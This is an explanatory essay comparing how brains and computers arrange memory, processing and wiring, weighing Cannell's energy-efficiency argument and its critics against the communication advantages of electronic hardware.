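# Locality and communication in brains and computers: whether brain architecture is a real advantage

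## How cortex and computers arrange memory, processing and wiring

Brains and computers keep their memory in different places. In the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, the junctions between nerve cells seem to hold much of what a person has learned, and those same junctions act on the signals passing through them. Most computers store numbers in memory chips and move them to a separate processor for each calculation. Locality is the degree to which a computation uses data stored physically close to where the computing happens. By that measure, the cortex looks much more local than an ordinary computer.

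Almost since the first electronic computers, people have asked whether the brain's arrangement is a real advantage. The question matters more now because artificial neural networks (the programs behind present-day AI) consist mostly of stored numbers that a machine has to fetch before it can use them. Some argue that this fetching wastes time and energy, and that brains largely avoid it. Others reply that electronic signals travel far faster than nerve impulses and that a computer can send data between any two of its parts, so the brain's reliance on nearby connections may just be a way of coping with wiring that is slow and uses a lot of resources.

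### The cortex

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* (Budd and Kisvárday, 2012) describes its parts in terms that go back to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. The cell body and its branching dendrites receive signals, a long fibre called the axon carries the cell's own signal away, and the axon's end branches pass it to other cells. The signal is a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and is nearly the same size every time. A neuron either fires a spike or doesn't, so it sends a stronger message by firing more spikes per second.

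Axons meet other neurons at synapses. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and changes the receiving cell's voltage. Synapses differ in strength, so the same spike can affect one cell strongly and another only slightly. Experience changes these strengths, and most neuroscientists think these changes are the basis of learning and memory, as the neurobiologist Liqun Luo explains in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018). Luo writes that the fastest synaptic transmission takes about a millisecond, and that an average mammalian neuron has about 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, whereas a transistor has three terminals in total. The human brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections.

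Estimates of the number of neurons making those connections vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, gives an average of 86 billion for the brain and 16 billion for the cortex, with most of the rest in the cerebellum. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, report higher cortical figures from another counting method, about 19 billion for women and 23 billion for men, with individuals ranging from 14.7 to 32 billion. Any calculation based on the number of cortical neurons is therefore uncertain by roughly a factor of two.

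The cortex is a sheet between 1 and 4.5 millimetres thick, averaging about 2.5, according to BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements. BioNumbers' *Surface area of the neocortex* gives its area as about 2,600 square centimetres. Spread flat, it would make a square about half a metre on a side, some two hundred times as wide as it is thick. Folding fits it into the skull, and two thirds of the surface lies inside the folds, according to Radiopaedia's *Cerebral cortex*. About 90% of the sheet is neocortex, which has six layers that differ in their cell types and in where their axons go.

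The cortical sheet is not uniform. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, cut the right cortical hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman into 101 slices, each two millimetres thick, and counted the cells in each. The number of neurons beneath a given patch of surface changed from front to back, as did the share of neurons with long-distance connections, which was highest at the front. This was one hemisphere of one person, so the exact gradients may not hold for everyone, but the variation is a reason not to multiply a single "typical" square millimetre up to a whole brain.

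Neuroscientists often describe the cortical sheet as a mosaic of columns. In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch, and found that neurons lying above one another tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus. He called such a vertical group a cortical column. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, trace how the term came to cover minicolumns (strands of cells within a radius of about 30 micrometres), columns proper (where responses shift about every half millimetre) and hypercolumns (which combine several sets of columns). Researchers still dispute whether any of these is a working unit or just a pattern in the tissue.

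Two kinds of tissue carry the cortex's wiring. Grey matter is the cortical sheet, densely packed with cell bodies, dendrites, synapses and short axons. Beneath it is white matter, made up of bundles of longer axons, most of them wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that makes spikes travel faster. Within grey matter, an axon's branches typically spread over two millimetres or less, though some axons run parallel to the surface for up to eight, according to *Robustness of connectome harmonics to local gray matter and long-range white matter*. The same paper gives lengths of under 40 millimetres for the shorter white-matter connections and 80 to 160 millimetres for the medium and long ones.

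Many of the shorter connections are U-shaped fibres that dip under one fold and come up in the next. *The Nomenclature of Human White Matter Association Pathways* repeats an estimate that they outnumber the long fibres within a hemisphere by at least ten to one, but cautions that several of the estimate's assumptions need confirming. They also take less material to build, since Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues (2025), in *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, found them thinner and less myelinated than long-range fibres. Axons join a large white-matter tract because they are heading the same way and leave it when they near their own targets, as *An estimation of the absolute number of axons* explains, so few of them may run its full length.

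### The computer

A von Neumann machine is a computer that keeps programs and data in a memory separate from the processor and moves them across a shared link. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to work out the design in the 1940s. John Backus, the creator of the Fortran programming language, gave the best-known description of the design's weak point in a 1977 lecture, later published as *Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?* In the passage that Wordyard (2007) quotes, Backus reduces the computer to a processor, a memory and a connecting tube that carries one word at a time. A word is the fixed-size chunk of data that the machine handles as a unit. Backus proposed calling the tube the von Neumann bottleneck.

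If a program has to do the same thing to thousands of words, each word must pass through the tube from memory to the processor, and the results must pass back. Backus (1982), in *Function-level computing*, wrote that this blocks parallel operation, but complained even more about programming languages, which in Backus's view had copied the tube and forced programmers to think one word at a time. The article also describes a hardware solution, a machine designed by Gyula Mago at the University of North Carolina with as many as a million small cells, each containing both a processor and a very small store. The idea of putting memory and processing together had therefore already been described by 1982, without reference to the brain.

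Engineers mostly put several memories between the processor and the main store instead. The principle predates Backus's complaint. In *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), von Neumann observes that fast memory is expensive (at least four vacuum tubes for every binary digit at the time) and that a calculation rarely needs all of its data at top speed. A machine can therefore have several levels of memory, each larger and slower than the one before. Large machines of the 1950s had between three and five levels.

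Today's computers still follow this plan, as the table shows for an accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. SRAM is a fast memory that usually uses six transistors per bit. DRAM uses one transistor and a tiny capacitor per bit, so it fits far more bits into the same space.

| Level | Where it sits | Distance to the arithmetic | Rough capacity for one accelerator |
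|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | Among the arithmetic units | Under a millimetre | Tens of megabytes in all |
| On-chip SRAM | Elsewhere on the same chip | Millimetres to a few centimetres | Tens to hundreds of megabytes |
| High-bandwidth DRAM | Stacks beside the chip, in the same package | A few centimetres at most | Tens to hundreds of gigabytes |
| Network | Other accelerators | Tens of centimetres to hundreds of metres | Whatever the data centre holds |

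The most common accelerator, the graphics processor or GPU, no longer fits Backus's picture very well, because it has thousands of arithmetic units where he drew one processor. These units work in clusters, each with its own registers and SRAM, and each cluster applies the same operation to many numbers in step. The link to DRAM carries thousands of bits at once. A GPU is loosely somewhat closer to the cortex than Backus's design is, since it spreads a good deal of memory among its processors. But that memory is too small to hold a large neural network, so most of the stored numbers stay in DRAM and still have to be moved to the processors.

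### One multiplication in each system

An artificial neuron takes a list of input values, multiplies each one by its own weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function *f*:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Each x is an activation, the output of an earlier neuron, and roughly corresponds to a biological neuron's firing. Each w is a weight, a stored number giving the strength of one connection, and roughly corresponds to a synapse's strength. Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying w by x and adding the result to a total.

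On a GPU, w₁ is initially stored as a pattern of electric charge in DRAM. The processor sends an address, and the memory chip reads out a row of cells and sends back a block containing w₁ and its neighbours. The block crosses about a centimetre of wiring to the processor chip, where it is stored in SRAM. From there w₁ travels a few more millimetres to a register beside an arithmetic unit. The activation x₁ takes a similar route, often a shorter one, because the chip may have just computed it and still have it in SRAM. The arithmetic unit multiplies the two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Once the total is complete, the chip applies *f* and writes y back to memory, or sends it over the network to another chip that holds the next part of the model. Other data soon overwrite the chip's copy of w₁, so the program has to fetch w₁ again the next time it needs it.

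In the cortex, the counterpart of x₁ is a neuron's firing. A spike starts near the cell body and runs down the axon into all of its branches, reaching about a thousand synapses. At each one it releases a chemical that drifts across a gap of about 20 nanometres and opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane. The stronger the synapse, the more current flows, so the synapse multiplies the signal by its strength, which stays where it is stored. Currents from many synapses then add up in the dendrites and cell body, and if the total is large enough, the receiving cell fires. Electronic circuits can add in the same way. The engineer Carver Mead points out in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) that currents flowing into one point of a circuit sum by themselves, using no extra resources.

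A computer moves both the weight and the activation to a separate processor, while the brain moves only the activation. How much this matters depends on the number of weights and activations. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, where every input connects to every output, has 100 million weights but only 20,000 activations going in and out. To run one input vector through this layer, a computer may have to fetch all 100 million weights from DRAM and use each only once.

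The standard way to reduce weight traffic is batching, which means processing many inputs together so that each fetched weight is used for all of them. With a batch of B inputs, the layer performs B times as many multiplications for the same 100 million fetches, so the weight traffic per multiplication falls by a factor of B. At B = 100, the number of activations grows to two million, still a fiftieth of the number of weights. A synapse would gain nothing from batching because its strength is used where it is stored.

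The brain compares less favourably with computers on the distance signals travel. The cortex uses its weights where they are stored, but its activations are only mostly local. A spike bound for a neighbouring cell travels a fraction of a millimetre, while one sent through a long white-matter tract covers 80 millimetres or more, several times the distance from a GPU's DRAM to its arithmetic units.

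A synapse also corresponds only loosely to a multiplication. A single spike is all or nothing, so a graded product requires a run of spikes or a group of cells. Release of the chemical is probabilistic, and the same neuron may respond differently to the same stimulus on two occasions. Some dendrites also amplify inputs that arrive together instead of just adding them, as Luo notes in the Nautilus essay. One synaptic event, the arrival of one spike at one synapse, may therefore amount to less than one multiplication or rather more, so every comparison of "operations" in brains and machines depends on an assumed conversion rate.

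### Four meanings of "advantage"

People who say that one system beats the other may be comparing energy, latency, bandwidth or storage capacity. Energy is the number of joules an operation or a whole task uses. Latency is the time one signal takes to get from sender to receiver. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link or a memory can deliver per second, and it matters whether the figure is for one link or for all of them together. Storage capacity is the number of bits the system can hold.

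A system can have high throughput but poor latency. Batching gets more work out of a GPU's bandwidth but makes latency worse, because early inputs have to wait for the batch to fill. The brain is slow at each step. Luo estimates that it performs about a thousand basic operations per second, against ten billion for a personal computer, a factor of ten million. Yet a professional tennis player can see a serve, move across the court and hit the ball back within a few hundred milliseconds. At a millisecond or more per synapse, no chain of neurons involved can be more than a few hundred synapses long, so the brain must do most of its work in parallel. Each axon can carry only about a thousand spikes per second, but the brain has billions of axons.

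Von Neumann made the first careful comparison in lectures he left unfinished when he died in 1957. *The Computer and the Brain* estimates that neurons took up less volume and used less energy than the components of the day, each by a factor of 10⁸ to 10⁹, and that the components were 10⁴ to 10⁵ times faster. Von Neumann concluded that an efficient brain would do many things at once, while an efficient machine would work more sequentially. The machine would then need more memory, because it would have to store the results of early steps until later steps used them.

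Von Neumann estimated the brain's storage capacity at 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, assuming that each of 10¹⁰ nerve cells takes in 14 bits a second for sixty years and that nothing is ever truly forgotten. Spread over 100 trillion synapses, that is nearly three million bits each, far more than neuroscientists now attribute to a synapse. He also could not have argued that brains gain by keeping memory and processing together, because nobody at the time knew where the brain's memory was. The book compares the state of knowledge to that of the Greeks who placed the mind in the diaphragm.

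The argument about locality begins with Mead, who worked at the California Institute of Technology and founded the field of neuromorphic chips, which imitate nervous tissue. In 1990 a typical microprocessor performed about ten million operations per second on one watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. For the brain, Mead assumed about 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving ten spikes a second, on a total of a few watts, which gives about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per synaptic event. By these figures, the brain was a billion times more efficient than the microprocessor and ten million times more efficient than the best digital technology Mead could then imagine. The estimate for the brain is uncertain. With Luo's figure of 100 trillion synapses and everything else unchanged, each event uses ten times as much energy and the brain's advantage shrinks tenfold.

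Stanford's *Our Technology*, a page from a group that builds neuromorphic chips, says that Mead's ten-million-fold forecast came true, comparing one computer instruction with one synaptic activation. But a single instruction on an accelerator can trigger thousands of multiplications.

Mead's explanation of the gap has held up better than his estimate of its size. An operation on a 1990 chip used about a million times the energy needed to switch one transistor. Mead attributed a factor of about 100 to wires, because most of the energy at each connection point in a circuit went into charging the wire and very little into the transistor. More local algorithms could recover this factor, and chips that Mead's group had built along those lines used 10 to 100 times less power. The remaining factor of 10,000 came from the number of transistors a digital chip switches for each operation, which moving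 the memory closer would not reduce.

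## The case that brains gain from keeping memory and computation together

Mead attributed only a factor of about 100 in the gap between chips and brains to wires. Later writers have argued that the wiring penalty is far larger for a big neural network, because a computer has to move the weights as well as the signals. The most detailed version of this argument is Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Cannell claims that the brain comes close to the best that ordinary hardware could do with ten watts, and much of the case depends on where the brain stores its weights.

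Cannell wrote in a discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) that one synaptic event does the work of three steps in an artificial network: it reads a weight from memory, multiplies it by an input and adds the product to a total, and then writes an adjusted weight back, since synapses change with use. A GPU training a network goes through the same steps, but each weight has to travel from the main memory and back.

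### The energy needed to move the weights

Cannell's central example is an artificial network as large as the brain, running on GPUs. The brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by Cannell's estimate, and each stores roughly five bits, which makes 10¹⁵ bits of weights. On a large GPU of 2021, the main memory was about three centimetres from the processor. Cannell takes the energy for sending a bit along a wire to be 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre. One pass through the network, in which the processors read every weight once, then uses

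10¹⁵ bits × 10⁻¹⁹ J per bit per nm × 3 × 10⁷ nm = 3,000 J.

At 100 passes per second, that comes to 300 kilowatts, not counting arithmetic. No single GPU could hold all the weights (Cannell thought it would take about a thousand), so the calculation treats every weight as three centimetres from some processor and ignores traffic between the GPUs.

The brain sends only the outputs of neurons over such distances. Cannell estimates that each neuron has about 10,000 synapses, so there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than synapses, and concludes that the brain's arrangement is about 10,000 times more efficient. With the figure of 1,000 connections per neuron in Luo's essay, the saving would be a thousandfold.

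The figure of 300 kilowatts is fair for a conventional artificial network, which uses all of its weights on every pass. It's much too high for a simulation of anything like a brain, because neurons are silent most of the time and a spike affects only the synapses on the axon of the neuron that fired. A simulator can leave all the other weights in memory. If each neuron fires once a second, the machine has to read 10¹⁵ bits per second instead of 10¹⁷, and the power falls from 300 kilowatts to three. Under Cannell's own assumption that the average synapse handles one event every two seconds, it falls to 1.5 kilowatts.

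Some of that saving would probably disappear in practice. A simulator that reads only the synapses of active neurons needs a list of where each synapse leads, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. In the worst case, the machine moves 42 bits per synapse instead of the five for the weight alone, which raises the power from three kilowatts to 25. Most connections are short, so a clever program could use shorter addresses, but GPUs also slow down when they read scattered data instead of dense blocks. The realistic power draw is probably between a few kilowatts and a few tens of kilowatts.

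The brain still has a large advantage because its signals travel much shorter distances. Cannell estimates that the brain's wiring uses about one watt, assuming that an average stretch of axon or dendrite carries ten bits per second. At 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, one watt corresponds to a billion metres of wiring, or five micrometres for each of 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses. A weight in the GPU example travels three centimetres, which is 6,000 times as far. The low firing rate reduces Cannell's wattage a hundredfold, but three kilowatts is still 3,000 times the brain's one watt, not far below the original advantage of 10,000.

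Cannell accepts that batching would further reduce the machine's power use per copy of the network. A thousand GPUs could run a thousand copies of the same brain-sized network at once, sharing each weight they fetch and using about one kilowatt per copy.

### The dispute over wire energy

All of these figures depend on the energy needed to send a bit along a wire, and Cannell's explanation of that energy has drawn heavy criticism. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, each of which passes the bit to the next and loses some energy as heat. The idea comes from the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit (about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature). Reliable signalling takes more, and Cannell allows up to one electronvolt per tile. This gives roughly 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre, or perhaps ten femtojoules at a lower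 voltage with elaborate error correction. Published measurements of wires on chips fall in about the same range, which Cannell took as strong support for the model.

The physicist Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, explains the same measurements without any tiles. A wire and the metal around it act as a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. To change the bit on the wire, the chip has to charge or discharge it, which uses energy in proportion to

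E = CV²

where C is the capacitance, which grows with the wire's length, and V is the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so chips put 500 millivolts on their wires too. By Byrnes's estimate, the wire alone would need only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal clearly above the noise. The voltage is therefore nearly a thousand times higher than it has to be, and because energy depends on its square, the wires use nearly a million times more energy than they have to.

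Byrnes's inputs give about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre for ordinary chips, close to the bottom of Cannell's range. The two accounts therefore nearly agree about today's hardware but disagree about how much it could improve. Byrnes lists several devices that might close the voltage gap, including tiny step-up converters and mechanical switches that respond to much lower voltages. Some of these work in laboratories, but Byrnes doesn't expect them in commercial chips any time soon.

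A cable provides a direct test of the tile model. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reproduces a prizewinner's calculation for 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable. If one watt goes in at five gigahertz, 94 milliwatts come out and the rest turns into heat. According to information theory, such a cable could carry about 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is around 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 1/200 of the lower end of Cannell's range.

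Cannell cited papers on chip scaling for the tile model, but a commenter on Byrnes's post found that the tiles in those papers describe the energy needed to copy one switch's output to several neighbours in the densest possible circuit. For long wires, the same papers use the capacitor formula.

Cannell replied that the claim had never covered every way of moving information. *Brain Efficiency* already made exceptions for light and superconductors, on the grounds that they were too bulky or impractical for the short wires inside a chip. DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objected that this makes the claim a judgement about engineering rather than a law of physics. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, so there is no minimum energy for moving a bit. In the comments, Cannell agreed to say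 "limits for conventional computation" more consistently.

In a comment on Byrnes's post, Cannell also regretted using the word "fundamental" and defended the narrower claim that engineers have to trade energy against space. Thick cables use little energy per bit, but nobody could pack billions of them into a chip. Cannell pointed out that brains seem to face the same tradeoff. The thinnest axons use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, while thicker, myelinated ones use about a twentieth of that, much like copper wires. Since evolution and engineering reached similar values with entirely different materials, Cannell suspects there is a hard limit on how small and energy-efficient a connection can be at the same time.

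Byrnes's argument is stronger. The capacitor formula is standard electronics and predicts the measured values at least as well as the tile model does, so those measurements aren't special evidence for tiles. Gietelink Oldenziel, a self-described layman who ran the contest and had once given a talk on Cannell's views, came to think the tile model was probably invalid, though many of the points about design trade-offs still seemed sensible.

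The weight-movement example mostly still holds, because it needs only a realistic energy per bit and doesn't depend on where that energy comes from. With Byrnes's figure of 11 femtojoules per millimetre, the power needed falls from 300 kilowatts to 33. But the example is weak evidence about future machines. If engineers achieved the full millionfold reduction that Byrnes thinks physics allows, moving all of the weights 100 times a second would take about a thirtieth of a watt.

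### Why flat chips run short of links

Others who hold this view emphasize bandwidth more than energy. An arithmetic unit can multiply and add far faster than memory can deliver weights, so without batching it is idle much of the time. The H100, an accelerator Nvidia released in 2022, roughly matches many estimates of the brain's operations per second. But it has only 80 gigabytes of main memory, so the 10¹⁵ bits in Cannell's example would fill the memory of about 1,560 H100s.

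An H100 reads its memory at a little over three terabytes per second, so reading all of it takes about 24 milliseconds. Spread over 1,560 of these chips, the network could therefore run at most about 40 passes per second. Adding chips would raise this limit, since each would have fewer weights to read, until communication between them became the bottleneck.

If each neuron fires only once a second and the machine reads only the weights it needs, 37 H100s would provide enough bandwidth, but it would still take 1,560 to hold the weights. GPUs are therefore short mainly of storage capacity for brain-like activity, and of both storage and bandwidth for a dense artificial network.

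Geometry makes the bandwidth problem worse as memories grow. Suppose a square memory chip has *n* cells along each side, so it holds M = *n*² cells, and suppose its links to the processor run along its edges. The number of links grows with *n*, which is the square root of M. The share of the memory that the processor can reach in one clock cycle is therefore roughly

√M / M = 1 / √M.

Making the memory four times as large only doubles the number of links, so the reachable share halves. With a million cells, about one in a thousand can be reached in each cycle, and with a trillion cells, one in a million. Shrinking the components doesn't solve the problem because, as Cannell notes, halving their width fits four times as many transistors on the chip but at best twice as many wires around its edge. The average distance from a cell to the processor also grows in proportion to √M, so each fetch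 from a larger memory uses more energy.

Actual hardware falls well short of even this ceiling. An H100 reads about 2,000 of its 80 billion bytes of memory per clock cycle, while the square-root ceiling would allow about 280,000. One reason is that external contacts are much larger than transistors.

The problem comes from putting a boundary between memory and arithmetic. A flat chip with an arithmetic unit beside every few memory cells would avoid it. The cortex avoids it too, because a synapse doesn't need a link to fetch its own strength. The cortex is also a thin sheet, but its long axons leave through the underside, so their number can grow with the sheet's area.

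### Stacking and heat

Chip designers can also stack memory directly on top of a processor and run links through the whole face of the chip instead of along its edge. The number of links then grows with the chip's area, so the reachable share stays the same as the chip gets wider, though it falls as the stack gets taller. For a cube of memory with links over its faces, the share falls only as one over the cube root of M. At a trillion cells, that is one in 10,000, a hundred times the flat chip's share.

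The vertical links are also short. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) reports that stacking memory on logic uses two to three times less power than today's side-by-side arrangement for the same bandwidth. Designs with custom connections can also raise the bandwidth. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) gives 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit for stacked DRAM, compared with three picojoules to move a bit three centimetres in Cannell's example. One pass over 10¹⁵ bits would therefore take 660 to 880 joules with stacked DRAM instead of 3,000. Cannell puts the gap at a factor of 10,000, and stacking would reduce it by a factor of about four.

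Heat limits how many layers engineers can stack, because each new layer of logic produces more of it while the surface available for cooling stays the same size. This is why *DeepStack* (2026), a study of stacked accelerators, treats temperature as a critical constraint. Heat also reduces the benefit of stacking. In *LaMoSys3.5D*, a rise from 65 to 105 degrees Celsius makes the logic leak about 20% more current and cuts usable memory bandwidth by about 10%, because hot DRAM has to refresh its contents more often.

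Brains avoid most of this trouble by running at low power. Cannell divides the brain's ten watts by an area of 0.01 square metres to get 1,000 watts per square metre. That area looks too small, because a one-litre sphere has a surface of nearly 0.05 square metres. The true figure is probably closer to 200 watts per square metre. The fastest stacked designs in *DeepStack* stay under 0.8 watts per square millimetre, or 800,000 watts per square metre. Blood vessels throughout the brain also carry heat out from the inside.

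Chips may get something similar. *DeepStack* lists several new cooling methods. One of them, which uses fine channels through the chip, can remove 14.1 kilowatts per square centimetre, well over a hundred times what the paper's own designs produce. So heat makes three-dimensional logic difficult and expensive, but not impossible.

A simpler remedy is to slow the chip down. *Challenges and Research Directions* suggests running stacked logic at a low clock speed and voltage, because a language model generating text does too little arithmetic with each weight to benefit from a faster processor. Cannell thinks evolution did something similar.

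### Whether a large, slow memory beats a small, fast one

Neurons are roughly a million times slower than transistors, and most people count this as a plain disadvantage. Cannell sees it as the price of a good bargain. If a machine uses every stored weight once per cycle, then

bandwidth = memory size × cycles per second.

For a fixed bandwidth, a larger memory must cycle more slowly. A brain with 10¹⁵ bits of weights and a top firing rate of about 1,000 spikes per second has a bandwidth of around 10¹⁷ bytes per second. A machine with the same bandwidth running at one gigahertz could use only about 125 megabytes of weights, roughly what an accelerator holds on the chip. If moving data takes most of the energy, both machines need similar power, and Cannell argues that the larger memory is the better use of it. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized machine that uses ten watts at 1,000 cycles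 per second would need ten megawatts at one gigahertz.

The comparison overstates the brain's bandwidth, though, because it assumes that neurons fire a thousand times a second. On ten watts, they fire about once a second on average, so the brain actually uses closer to 10¹⁴ bytes per second, and most of its synapses are idle at any moment. Cannell's trade-off still holds at the lower figure, since an idle synapse stores its weight using little energy, but a fast machine has far less bandwidth to match.

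Cannell argues that the extra memory is worth more than the extra speed, mainly because a learning machine needs somewhere to keep what it has learned. A small, fast machine would forget earlier lessons and spend its time relearning them. In support, Cannell estimates that a person takes in about a million bits per second after compression, for about a billion seconds, or 10¹⁵ bits in total. This equals the capacity of the synapses, which Cannell doubts is a coincidence.

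The match may well be a coincidence. People forget nearly everything they see and hear, so there is no obvious reason for the brain's storage to equal its total input. The method is also very sensitive to its assumptions. Von Neumann multiplied a rate of input by a lifetime in much the same way and got 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, nearly 300,000 times more. The general point about learning doesn't depend on the match, because a network with more weights can store more.

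Fixed weights also have a disadvantage, which the essay mentions only briefly. Many artificial vision systems apply one small set of weights at every position in an image. A detector for vertical edges might have nine weights, which a computer can store once and reuse a million times. A brain can't easily carry a synapse's strength to another part of the visual field, so it has to learn and store a separate detector for each place. Cannell calls such sharing difficult or impossible for slow hardware like the brain, and counts the lack of it as a handicap in learning from limited data. Some of the brain's huge memory may therefore hold near-copies that a computer wouldn't need.

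Speed can also replace memory in ordinary calculation. A commenter on the essay gave the example of computing the sine of an angle. A program with only two clock cycles must look up the answer in an enormous table, while one with 200 cycles can compute it from a short formula and store almost nothing. Neurons are too slow to run methods that need thousands of quick steps in a row, so evolution could never have found them, but some of those methods might do the brain's work with much less memory.

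Cannell answered that the usual way of counting steps ignores the energy needed to fetch data from a distance, and that parallel methods with plenty of local memory are generally better once that energy is included. This is a good reply for tasks like vision, which split naturally into many small parts, but a weaker one where each step depends on the previous result. A lookup table can replace such a calculation only if its possible inputs are few enough to list.

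## The case that computers communicate better than brains

Cannell's energy argument is mainly about moving weights. People who think computers have the better design usually start with how slowly signals travel between neurons. The fastest axons carry spikes at about 100 metres per second, while signals in cables and optical fibres travel at roughly two thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 kilometres per second. On this view, the cortex keeps most of its connections short because its wiring is poor, and a designer with better wires would have no reason to copy it.

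### How large a brain or a machine can be

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out how large a system can be if a signal has to get from any part to any other and back within ten milliseconds. A one-way trip can then take at most five milliseconds, so the greatest distance across the system is

d = signal speed × 0.005 s.

For axons, Bostrom uses a speed of 120 metres per second, which gives d = 0.6 metres. A sphere that wide has a volume of πd³/6, or 0.11 cubic metres. For electronic signals at 70% of the speed of light, d is about 1,050 kilometres and the volume is 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres. Bostrom's arithmetic is right, and so is his comparison of this sphere to a dwarf planet, since it would be slightly wider than Ceres. The signals differ in speed by a factor of 1.75 million, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter,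 rounds to about two million. Cubing the unrounded ratio shows that the volumes differ by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁸.

The 110-litre limit for brains, nearly a hundred times the size of a human brain, understates the constraint from latency because most axons are much slower than 120 metres per second. At 12 metres per second, the sphere would be six centimetres wide and hold about a tenth of a litre, far less than a human brain. Bostrom's own notes give delays of up to 100 milliseconds within the central nervous system.

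The figure for machines is generous too. A processor running at two gigahertz would wait 20 million clock cycles for a reply that took ten milliseconds. Anders Sandberg's essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a machine that a signal must cross in every clock cycle. With nanosecond cycles, the machine can be only centimetres wide. With a radius of 6,000 kilometres, it can manage only 25 cycles per second, which is slower than many neurons fire. A larger machine could still be useful, but its processors would have to work roughly as the cortex does, using mostly nearby data and sending long-distance messages only occasionally.

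Bostrom recognises that communication delays would be a problem for very fast minds. A message takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world, which would feel like more than a day to a digital mind running a million times faster than a human one. Bostrom expects that such minds would move into the same building if they had to work together closely.

The problem also arises inside a single computer. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell considers a machine ten centimetres square, packed with transistors as densely as possible, that carries out one instruction at a time. If every instruction needs data from a random place in memory, the machine can perform only a few billion operations per second, however fast its transistors are, because light takes a third of a nanosecond to travel ten centimetres.

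### Connecting any two points

Computers can also change where their signals go. An axon's spikes always travel to the same synapses, and growing new synapses takes far longer than a thought. A message in a computer network carries an address that switches use to route it, so a sender can send each message to a different place.

Switches save a great deal of wiring. Linking 1,000 processors directly to one another would take 499,500 links. With switches, each processor may need only one link, plus a share of those between the switches. The cortex has no such switches. A neuron with 1,000 targets directly reaches one in 16 million of the 16 billion cortical neurons. Its signal could reach at most a million cells in two steps and a billion in three, so it would need at least four steps to reach them all. Each neuron on the way would also combine the signal with many other inputs, so the message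 wouldn't arrive intact.

Some AI models depend on this flexibility. DeepSeek's language model V3.1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each word or piece of a word. Most of the weights belong to sub-networks called experts, and the model picks a few experts for each word or piece. When the experts are spread over many chips, the network sends the activations to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Brains can do something similar when attention strengthens some signals and weakens others, but a brain needs an existing connection for every route it might use.

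Switching also delays messages, because a switch takes time to read the address and choose an exit, and messages have to queue if too many are going the same way. Even without a queue, a fast switch adds around a tenth of a microsecond, long enough for light to travel 20 metres along a fibre.

In an argument on LessWrong, a specialist in parallel computing said that switches were the main obstacle to building very large parallel machines. The usual theory of parallel algorithms assumes direct connections between processors, as in the brain, but real machines use switches, and the specialist said the difference begins to matter even in machines of quite modest size. The specialist argued that more bandwidth wouldn't help because people don't yet know how to design algorithms for switched networks. A critic replied that the real problem was the shortage of links on a flat chip, which forces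 designers to share them through switches, and proposed building chips in three dimensions.

The specialist answered that software can arrange the processors of a flat machine into a network with many more dimensions. One such network is the hypercube, in which each processor has one neighbour along every dimension. Software can do this, but the messages still have to cross the physical links. A hypercube of about a million processors has 524,288 links between its two halves, while a flat square grid of the same size has 1,024 across its middle. Each of those physical links would have to carry the traffic of 512 virtual ones, which is fine when few of the virtual links are busy but very slow when all of them are. Another commenter asked for a paper showing how to get around this, and the specialist said there was no literature on putting the idea into practice, though a few companies had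 working systems.

The critic has the better argument. A switch lets a machine use its links more flexibly but doesn't add links. Switching helps most when messages are few and their destinations change. When the same two parts exchange signals all the time, a dedicated wire can carry them without addresses or queues, so a brain may lose little by having only dedicated wires for such traffic.

### Using one weight in many places

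A computer can also send the same weight to many places, as with the nine-weight edge detector. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a network without sharing would need about nine million weights to look for the same edge everywhere. Sharing also speeds up learning, because every position in every picture helps to adjust the same nine weights. A separate detector for the top left corner would learn only from what appears there.

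Moving the weights adds little overhead here and brings a large benefit, whereas Cannell treats it as pure overhead in the example of a brain-sized network. The nine weights fit easily into the registers beside the arithmetic units, so the chip has to fetch them from main memory only once.

Brains can reuse their synapses over time. The same neurons handle one word after another, and people move their eyes to bring different parts of a scene to the sharpest part of the retina. Reusing synapses this way takes longer than examining every position at once, and the brain has to remember what it found earlier.

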